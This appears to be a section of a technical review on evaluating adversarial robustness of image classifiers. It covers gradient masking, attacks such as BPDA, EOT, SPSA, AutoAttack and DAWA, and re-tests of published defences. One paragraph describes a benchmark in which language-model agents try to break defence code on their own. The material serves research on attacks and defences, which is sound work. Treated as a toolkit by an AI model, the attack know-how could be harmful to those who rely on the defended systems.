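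The 11.4% may be too favourable, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and so gives gradient-based attacks little guidance. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked their own rounding network with a wide range of methods, including some that ignored gradients and others that treated the rounding step as if it passed the gradient through unchanged. At ε = 0.3, the rounding network kept 64% accuracy, compared with 88% for Mądry and colleagues' network and 0% for an ordinary one. Rounding alone can thus provide much, but not all, of the L∞ robustness that adversarial training achieves on MNIST.

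Adversarial training also discovers thresholds without help. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their robust MNIST networks, they found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel x and computes ReLU(αx − β), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the three filters of one of these networks as approximately

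$$\text{ReLU}(0.6(x-0.3)), \quad \text{ReLU}(1.34(x-0.3)), \quad \text{ReLU}(0.86(x-0.7)).$$

All three output 0 for a background pixel, even after an attacker has raised it to 0.3, the perturbation budget used to train the network.

Thresholds alone are not enough. Mądry and colleagues tried to build them and the network's other learned features in by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. Rounding may have worked better because it also removes changes to ink pixels. The filters above do not, so lowering an ink pixel from 1 to 0.7 cuts the middle filter's output from 0.94 to 0.54.

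The protection is also narrow. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20° before running their L∞ attack, and accuracy fell to 65% for both the rounding network and Mądry and colleagues' network, although rotation alone caused less than 5% error. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, accuracy fell below 50%.

### L∞-trained MNIST networks under L2 attack

Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also resisted L2 attacks using PGD, with quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. Schott and colleagues ran many more L2 attacks on the public version of the network. Each entry below gives the median distance to an error, followed by accuracy at a budget of 1.5.

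| L2 attack | Uses gradients | Ordinary network | L∞-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Yes | 1.2 / 18% | 9.0 / 91% |
| PGD | Yes | 1.1 / 13% | 4.8 / 88% |
| Boundary Attack | No | 1.2 / 21% | 1.4 / 37% |
| Best of all L2 attacks for each image | | 1.1 / 8% | 1.4 / 35% |

The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. On the ordinary network it did slightly worse than PGD, as expected of an attack with less information. On the L∞-trained network it did far better than PGD, which is a sign of gradient masking. The L∞-trained network's median distance of 1.4 is only a little above the ordinary network's 1.1. When Schott and colleagues counted changed pixels instead, the L∞-trained network was weaker than the ordinary one, with a median of 4 pixels against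 9.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the thresholds. The threshold filters output 0 for a background pixel of 0, and still output 0 if the pixel changes slightly. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about which pixels would affect the network if they rose above 0.3. This does not matter for an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3, who cannot raise background pixels past that point. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2 can raise 16 pixels to 0.5, but PGD cannot identify which 16 to raise.

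They measured the effect on 1,000 test images at an L2 budget of 2. The last row of the table is for a network they trained on the strongest of the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks for each image. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

| Training | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary Attack | Best attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| L∞ | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
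| L2 | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| L∞, L2 and L1 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

A tester using only PGD and Carlini–Wagner would conclude that L∞ training protects against L2 attacks slightly better than L2 training does. With the Boundary Attack included, the L∞-trained network is 60 points worse. The network trained on all three norms also learned thresholds, so training on strong gradient-based attacks can mask gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports the same problem in many MNIST training runs that combined several norms.

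The gradient masking seen on MNIST did not appear on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh attacked L∞-trained networks on both datasets under an L1 budget, using a gradient-based attack and a gradient-free one. On MNIST, accuracy was 66.9% under the gradient-based attack and 15.0% under the gradient-free attack. On CIFAR-10, it was 19.4% under the gradient-based attack and 52.7% under the gradient-free attack, so the gradients were useful there. This fits Croce and Hein's L2 results, where the choice of attack mattered most on the L∞-trained MNIST network.

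Tramèr and Boneh argue against abandoning MNIST. If a method cannot make a network robust to several norms on such a simple dataset, they see little reason to expect it to succeed on a harder one. This is a good argument for using MNIST to rule methods out, but it gives no reason to expect a method that has succeeded only on MNIST to work on harder datasets.

### Methods that help only on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs and broke all of them. They also warned against testing on MNIST alone, because its security properties appear to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

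Carlini and Wagner found that one detector worked on MNIST because of the blank border around the digits. The detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a combination of fixed patterns, ranked by how much they vary across the training images. Adversarial examples contained unusually large amounts of the lowest-ranked patterns. On MNIST, these patterns lie mostly in the border, where the top two rows of pixels, for example, are entirely 0 in 99.9% of images. Ordinary attacks change some of these pixels, which makes the altered images easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, the same analysis found no difference between adversarial and original images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knows about the detector can evade it by leaving the border unchanged.

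Another detector compared an image's activations in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class, and rejected images that looked unusual. It detected Carlini–Wagner examples on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial example looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack to evade the detector on MNIST, and the mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.81 with it. On CIFAR-10, the detector did not increase the distance.

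Two further detectors were networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. On MNIST, they detected at least 98% of Carlini–Wagner examples that were not designed to evade them. On CIFAR-10, they detected 70% of such examples but also rejected 40% of the unmodified images.

One detector did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. It measured how much predictions varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, and it increased the distance by 95% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on MNIST. But the mean distance on the undefended CIFAR-10 network was only 0.169, about a twelfth of the MNIST figure. A 95% increase would raise it to about 0.33, still below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

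Schott and colleagues' own defence learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. On MNIST, it had 99.0% clean accuracy and 80% accuracy against attacks with an L2 budget of 1.5, the latter by far the best result in their comparison. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unmodified images correctly.

The effect of extra training data may also depend on the dataset. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, trained ordinary networks on increasing amounts of data, adding computer-generated images once the real ones ran out. Accuracy under attack, measured only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack, first fell and then rose. The rise began earliest on MNIST and latest on CIFAR-10, so the same increase in data could raise this accuracy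 on MNIST but lower it on CIFAR-10. It is uncertain whether the rise reflects real robustness. Sun and colleagues found that the networks' gradients shrank as their softmax outputs approached 0 and 1. They took this as a sign of real robustness, but the same effect had made defensive distillation look more robust than it was.

### What is different about SVHN

SVHN images have the same format as CIFAR-10 images, but results on SVHN are harder to interpret for several reasons.

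Researchers can train on SVHN's core images alone or add some or all of the easier extra ones. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that adding the extra images to robust training significantly improved robust accuracy, and that replacing their true labels with a model's predictions reduced that accuracy by less than 1%. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) trains its defence on the core set plus 80,000 randomly chosen extra images. If one defence uses the extra images and another does not, the difference in their scores may come from the data.

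CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, but SVHN's 26,032 test images include 5,099 ones and only 1,660 eights. A classifier that always answers "1" therefore scores 19.6% on SVHN, whereas any constant answer scores 10% on CIFAR-10. No attack can change a constant answer, so the SVHN classifier's robust accuracy is also 19.6% at every budget. Low scores on SVHN thus need a baseline of 19.6% rather than 10%. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments at 12/255, for example, GradAlign's 24.0% accuracy under PGD was only about 4 points above that baseline.

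Failing networks sometimes assign most inputs to the most common class. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (2017) describes this happening without an attack, in a network that was learning to transfer from labelled MNIST digits to unlabelled SVHN digits. It came to label most SVHN images "1", the most common digit in that dataset.

The average can also hide large differences between digits. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that 3 and 8 had the highest clean error rates in an ordinary SVHN network. After adversarial training, these two digits had the largest rise in clean error and the smallest drop in error under attack. SVHN has about three times as many ones as eights, so the same gain in accuracy on ones raises the overall score about three times as much as it would on eights.

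FGSM training with a random start works on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but fails on SVHN through catastrophic overfitting. Multi-step training can fail on SVHN as well. *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024) describes L2 training with eight-step PGD on both datasets, using the same type of network. On SVHN, training collapsed at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 and at larger budgets, so the reported results stop at 0.4.

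The proposed explanation is that many SVHN images have a counterfactual example, an altered version that belongs to another class, at an L2 distance of only about 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 could then move a training image halfway to another class, where its correct label is ambiguous. The same limit applies to a 4 and a 9 on MNIST, but at a much larger distance. This explanation remains a hypothesis, and the training settings may have contributed to the collapse.

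SVHN has no standard perturbation budget, so researchers choose their own. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* uses an L∞ budget of 0.05, or nearly 13/255, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion use 8/255 and 12/255.

### The same methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained and tested the same methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with perturbations of up to 8/255. With ten-step PGD training, accuracy under attack was almost equal, at 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and 52.1% on SVHN, but the SVHN network had higher clean accuracy and so lost 8 points more. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network was also 40 points more accurate than always predicting the most common class, compared with about 32 points for the SVHN network.

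The gaps between methods changed even more. GradAlign was 2.4 points behind PGD training on CIFAR-10 and 10 points behind on SVHN. Someone who tested only on CIFAR-10 could also choose random-start FGSM training for its speed without learning that it fails on SVHN.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, also ran the same attack on both datasets, targeted L∞ PGD with 100 steps. For each successful adversarial example, they measured how much it changed the output of four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. A large change suggests that the attack exploited a pattern in the data that all the networks learned, while a small change suggests a weakness peculiar to the attacked network. On both datasets, weak attacks on ordinary networks often relied on such individual weaknesses, and stronger attacks relied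 mainly on shared patterns.

Adversarial training raised the budget needed to exploit the shared patterns to 32/255 on CIFAR-10, but only to 16/255 on SVHN. The mechanism therefore seems to carry over between the datasets, though at a different budget. Part of the twofold difference may come from the networks rather than the images, because Crawford and colleagues used a 50-layer network for CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer one for SVHN.

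### A 2026 comparison on all three datasets

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, took three networks pretrained for ImageNet classification and fine-tuned them on unmodified images from each dataset. They then tested each network with random noise, FGSM and PGD at ε from 0.001 to 0.5. The table gives clean accuracy and the lowest and highest accuracy under each test.

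| Network | Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Clean | 99.5% | 92.4% | 95.3% |
| | Noise | 7.3–73.6% | 40.3–51.2% | 65.1–71.7% |
| | FGSM | 36.9–77.4% | 23.0–48.2% | 36.2–68.3% |
| | PGD | 31.9–59.0% | 23.2–49.4% | 34.2–66.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | Clean | 99.7% | 88.4% | 93.9% |
| | Noise | 24.7–76.3% | 17.2–50.8% | 26.8–68.2% |
| | FGSM | 33.2–78.2% | 17.7–50.8% | 26.8–68.2% |
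| | PGD | 21.2–69.2% | 17.6–48.7% | 28.3–67.8% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Clean | 99.5% | 86.2% | 93.4% |
| | Noise | 90.1–92.3% | 32.7–43.1% | 57.7–69.5% |
| | FGSM | 10.2–96.1% | 12.9–36.8% | 20.2–67.9% |
| | PGD | 69.6–91.1% | 14.4–41.7% | 22.8–67.9% |

John and Behmanush conclude that robustness varies with the dataset and that MobileNet does well against attacks on MNIST, but their figures do not support a conclusion about MobileNet. Its lowest MNIST accuracy was 10.2% under FGSM, the worst of the three networks, and 69.6% under PGD, the best. PGD should be at least as strong as FGSM at the same budget, so the 69.6% almost certainly reflects a failed attack. All nine of the lowest PGD figures are also too high for ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey and so limit accuracy to the share of the most common class.

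The highest figures are suspicious too. On the 0-to-1 scale, an ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, and random noise that small should have almost no effect. Yet ResNet50's best accuracy under noise was 73.6% on MNIST and 51.2% on CIFAR-10, far below its clean accuracy. Clipping standardised inputs to the wrong range could cause this loss, but the published details are not enough to confirm it. The noise and FGSM results for DenseNet on SVHN are also identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

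On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, ResNet50 ranks first, DenseNet second and MobileNet third by their lowest figures under each attack, FGSM and PGD. On MNIST, the order is the same under FGSM, but MobileNet ranks first under PGD. The agreement between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is weak evidence that the ranking carries over, since the same faults in the test could have affected the results on both datasets.

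## Why do some defences pass strong standard attacks and still fail?

PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack both follow the gradient of the defended model, so a defence that makes the gradient useless can stop both attacks without removing any adversarial examples. Networks sometimes learn this gradient masking during training, as the FGSM-trained ones did. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence makes the masking unavoidable.

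### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. A tiny change within that range leaves the code the same, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it makes no progress. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. Numerical errors can have the same effect.

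Other defences are random. Stochastic activation pruning switches off some of the network's units at random each time the network runs, so the attacker computes a gradient for one selection of units and the network classifies the image with another. If brightening a pixel raises the loss under 60% of the selections and lowers it by the same amount under the other 40%, an attack that computes one gradient per step will move the pixel the wrong way in 40% of its steps.

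The third problem is that long computations can make gradients extremely small or large. Before classifying an image, PixelDefend alters it to make it more probable under a generative model of ordinary images. Backpropagation through such a procedure multiplies many factors together. If each of 100 steps scales the gradient by 0.8, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about five billion, and if each scales it by 1.2, it grows by a factor of about 80 million.

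### Recovering a useful gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to handle a blocked step. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but computes the gradient as if the blocked step were a similar smooth function. Many input-processing defences return an image close to the original, so the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged, with a slope of 1.

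Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest 0.1, and the classifier then computes the score 2 × (0.57 − rounded pixel), which is positive when the label is correct. At a pixel value of 0.50, the score is 0.14. Rounding has a slope of zero there, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. BPDA ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, obtains −2, and brightens the pixel to lower the score. With steps of 0.02, the pixel moves to 0.52 and 0.54, which both round to 0.5, and then to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and gives a score of −0.06. The first two steps don't change the score, which illustrates why BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. The forward pass has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the defence in the forward pass as well as the gradient computation, the attack became many times weaker or failed.

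The remedy for randomness is to average the gradient over many random draws before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). If t₁ to t_k are random versions of the defence's transformation, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_i(x), y).$$

In the example with the 60% and 40% selections, an average over 100 draws has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time.

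When a defence processes images through a long computation, the attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through it by searching only among images that the processing would leave unchanged. The attacker can also use BPDA to approximate the gradient of the whole procedure.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the original papers' threat models. Two of the seven were for ImageNet, and one was a method for detecting adversarial examples. The table shows the other four.

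| Defence | Dataset and budget | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% accuracy | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 80% accuracy | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | One-step attack only | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 about 3.9 | Under 5% misclassified, with no L2 limit | 55% |

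The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and the related cascade method. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for either.

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%, because the developers had trained the network on examples from an attack that worked poorly against the encoding. Their own results showed signs of this weakness, since their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while examples transferred from another adversarially trained network cut it to 67%.

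Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar generated one, partly succeeds. Athalye and colleagues searched among the generator's images and found adversarial examples at a mean L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended network. A perfect version of the defence would return these images unchanged, and the classifier would misclassify them. The real defence searches imperfectly for the closest image, which often changes the input enough to undo the attack. The same researchers then used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 55%. It is unknown how much of that 55% is real robustness, because it depends on an inaccuracy in the defence's search that a better attack might overcome.

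### Selecting for weak attacks

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true risk and the risk the attack measures. For example, a model with 60% accuracy under PGD but a true robust accuracy of 35% has an obscurity of 25 percentage points. A researcher who tries many designs and keeps the one with the best score may be selecting for robustness or for obscurity, and the score doesn't show which.

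To detect obscurity, they used an attack called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which needs no gradients. It picks a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, and compares the loss a short distance s away in both directions:

$$g = \frac{L(x + s v,\, y) - L(x - s v,\, y)}{2s}\; v .$$

The average of many such estimates replaces the gradient. Because the two points are a finite distance apart, the estimate can reflect changes beyond a flat stretch or a small bump.

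On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their version of PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under FGSM examples transferred from the undefended network. SPSA reduced this to under 10%, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues obtained with BPDA. Two very different attacks thus both show that PixelDefend has little robustness. An adversarially trained network had 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, which succeeded on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. This is good evidence that PGD had not missed many adversarial examples for this network.

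They also tested a detector that rejects images that a generative model assigns a low probability. With a threshold that rejected 1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it caught 99.7% of PGD examples. When they changed the attack to also raise the image's probability under the generative model, the detector caught none of the examples.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, most developers of defences were running adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech. Nearly all the original papers had attempted an adaptive attack, yet all thirteen defences proved weaker than claimed. They reported every defence they chose, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas,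 so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. The table gives six of the CIFAR-10 results, all under L∞ attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Budget | Original | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | Keeps only the largest outputs in each layer | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ on the wrong classes | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
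| Error-correcting codes | Each network separates the classes into two different groups | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Averages predictions over blends with other images | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one detector per class and rejects doubtful images | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

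The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. In the version the group attacked, k was 10% of the layer. Suppose a layer of four units produces (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) and k is 2. The layer passes on (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). A tiny change to the image may raise the third output to 0.51, and the layer then passes on (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0). If the next layer gives the second unit a weight of 2 and the third a weight of −2, their joint contribution jumps from 1.00 to −1.02. The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump, because it describes only what happens while the same two units remain the largest.

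The defence makes the network's gradients useless on purpose. Its developers assumed that attacks without gradients are always weaker than attacks with them, so they expected such a network to be safe. They tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with examples transferred from a separately trained copy, and reported 13.1% accuracy after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training.

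Tramèr and his co-authors first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss rose and fell erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin between the top two logits along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. Because an attack would have to measure the slope over a much larger area, they averaged gradient estimates from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255. This largely cancelled out the jumps and left the overall trend. After 100 steps of this attack, the defended network had 0% accuracy with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture without the defence keeps over 40%, so the defence had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

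Some of the original adaptive attacks failed simply because they had not run for long enough. Against the ensemble diversity defence, tripling PGD's step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of iterations from 10 to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 iterations lowered it to 10%. Three repetitions brought it to 7%. A different attack, which like the Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, then reduced it to 0%. None of these changes was specific to the defence.

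Other evaluations used the wrong loss. In asymmetrical adversarial training, the detector with the highest score decides the class. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising all the scores together, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The re-test targeted one wrong class at a time and pushed its score above the others. For Mixup inference, the original attack averaged the finished perturbations from several weak attacks. Attacking the full blending procedure directly brought accuracy to within 1.4 points of the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

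### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the need for such skill. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the testing guide by Carlini and colleagues could overestimate robustness, and they put this down to the need to tune attacks afresh for every defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

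1. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD on a second loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. The minimum-norm attack FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein fixed the settings for all datasets, models and norms, so the tester has nothing to adjust. Each run of the gradient-based attacks takes 100 iterations. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations. It halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since.

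The second loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its untargeted form it is

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives the same value, so the inflated logits that made defensive distillation look robust would not affect this loss.

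Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models without randomness, and the remaining result differed by 0.03 points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for 8. AutoAttack also lowered all nine results for randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points. For the randomised defences, it averaged gradients over 20 draws and left out the FAB attack, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can return them to the correct class.

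| Network | Norm and budget | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | L∞ 0.3 | 98.5% | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| MNIST, largest fall | L∞ 0.3 | 98.9% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | L∞ 8/255 | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues | L∞ 8/255 | 83.3% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, largest fall | L∞ 8/255 | 92.8% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
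| CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues | L2 0.5 | 89.1% | 67.6% | 66.4% |

These drops in accuracy changed the ranking of defences. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest reported accuracy at 8/255 fell from 68.7% to 36.5%, below the much older network of Mądry and colleagues. Under L2, the five CIFAR-10 networks lost only 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points, but the second and third still changed places.

AutoAttack's four attacks fail on different models. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but fell to 0% under APGD with the DLR loss. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest or joint strongest of the four on all nine networks, which fits the earlier evidence that robust MNIST networks mask their gradients. One of these networks has a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% under attack, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at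 most 0.64% of the test images.

### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a definitive one. Tramèr and his co-authors had already built tailored attacks against four of the same defences, and these completely broke two that AutoAttack only weakened. AutoAttack left k-winners-take-all with 18.5% accuracy, while the tailored attack left it with 0.16%. Of AutoAttack's component attacks, FAB had no effect on that network, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, caused most of the drop in accuracy. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to a defence that detects and rejects images.

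A more recent type of defence exploits the way standard attacks define success. For a problem with ten classes, the network has twenty outputs, a real one and a "dummy" one for each class. Training pushes clean images of cats towards "cat" and adversarial images of cats towards "dummy cat". At test time, the defence maps "dummy cat" back to "cat", so either output counts as correct.

Suppose a cat image has logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dummy cat and 2 for dog. A standard attack tries to raise any other logit above cat's. The easiest way is to raise dummy cat, say to 5, with cat at 3 and dog at 2.5. This meets the attack's criterion, so the search can end there, but the defence counts dummy cat as cat and still outputs "cat". To change the output, the attack must raise a different class above both cat and dummy cat.

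Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that lowers both logits together. It weights the loss for the real class by

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_{\text{real}} - z_{\text{dummy}})}}$$

and the loss for the dummy class by 1 − α. With c = 2, close to the best value they found for the first defence below, and logits of 3 and 5, α is about 0.02, so the attack works almost entirely on the dummy. They tested three dummy-class defences on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. DUCAT is the name of the dummy-class method, and the first part of each name is the form of adversarial training combined with it.

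| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT + DUCAT | 88.8% | 62.7% | 58.6% | 32.0% | 29.5% |
| MART + DUCAT | 80.7% | 57.8% | 50.2% | 40.7% | 39.8% |
| Consistency-AT + DUCAT | 89.5% | 63.8% | 57.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% |

AutoAttack overstated the robustness of the three versions by 10 to 29 percentage points and reversed their ranking. The MART version has the lowest accuracy of the three under AutoAttack but the highest under DAWA. None of the three reaches the 44.0% accuracy that the network of Mądry and colleagues has under AutoAttack, although that network is a different size.

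A tester might recover part of the difference more simply by giving AutoAttack only the larger logit of each pair, so that it works with ten classes instead of twenty and its criterion matches the defence's. The comparison by Yu and colleagues doesn't include this test, but they found that a near-abrupt switch between the two logits, which comes close to attacking only the larger one, worked less well than a gradual weighting.

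### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

The first attempts to go beyond AutoAttack automated the choice of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles an ensemble from existing attacks, including AutoAttack's own components. Such a program can find a better combination, but a dummy-class defence would still appear robust if all the attacks used the same definition of success.

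*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language model agents can break defences on their own. An agent receives the paper that describes a defence and the code that implements it, and has to produce adversarial images that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 more from a teaching course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the published ones. The agent that did best on the published ones broke 21% of them and 54% of the teaching versions. Giving the agents a paper that already described a successful attack did not help much, so the difficulty probably lay more in working with messy research code than in having the right idea.

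These figures date from March 2025. Language models have since become far better at long programming tasks, so the 21% figure no longer reflects what agents can do.

While building the benchmark, Carlini, Rando and their co-authors also found that few defences can be re-tested. Of 211 suitable papers with public code, they could get the code for only 46 to run after a few hours of effort on each. Most of the failures came from outdated software and missing instructions.

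### A standard attack or a tailored one?

Tramèr and his co-authors argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Dummy classes are a later example. They want papers to focus on adaptive attacks and move the rest to an appendix. Their argument is convincing for a fixed attack such as AutoAttack, but weaker for an agent that reads the defence and writes a new attack for it, which is the task in AutoAdvExBench.

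The main weakness of tailored attacks is that their strength depends on who designs them. The developers of a defence know it best, but they gain nothing by breaking it, and most of the adaptive attacks re-examined in 2020 came from developers. This also makes comparisons harder. If one defence scores 45% under its developers' attack and another scores 40% under a specialist's, the first may only have faced a weaker attack. AutoAttack applies the same procedure to both, and its developers' re-tests caught large errors without any knowledge of the individual defences. It can even outperform a specialist's attack. On an adversarially trained ME-Net, it left 26.3% accuracy, compared with 32% for the tailored attack, though the two groups may have tested different versions.

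AutoAttack is more reliable on its own for some defences than for others. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the few methods that withstand adaptive tests, although it lowers clean accuracy and protects poorly outside the threat model used in training. An ordinary network trained this way has little for a tailored attack to exploit, so AutoAttack's figure is probably close to the network's true robust accuracy. A defence that adds a processing step, randomness or extra outputs needs to be tested with a tailored attack as well. The tester can run both attacks and keep the worse result for each image, as Athalye and colleagues recommend for any set of attacks.

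## How should clean and robust accuracy be reported together?

A defence that lowers clean accuracy causes extra errors even when nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are rare and errors on adversarial images are cheap, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. If a share q of the images that a classifier receives are adversarial, its overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy} + q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

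Readers need both clean and robust accuracy to work out whether a defence reduces total errors. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the ordinary network had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under PGD, while the PGD-trained network had 87.3% and 45.8%. The PGD-trained network therefore makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 16% of images are adversarial. If an error on an adversarial image counts ten times as much as an error on a clean one, the threshold falls to about 2%.

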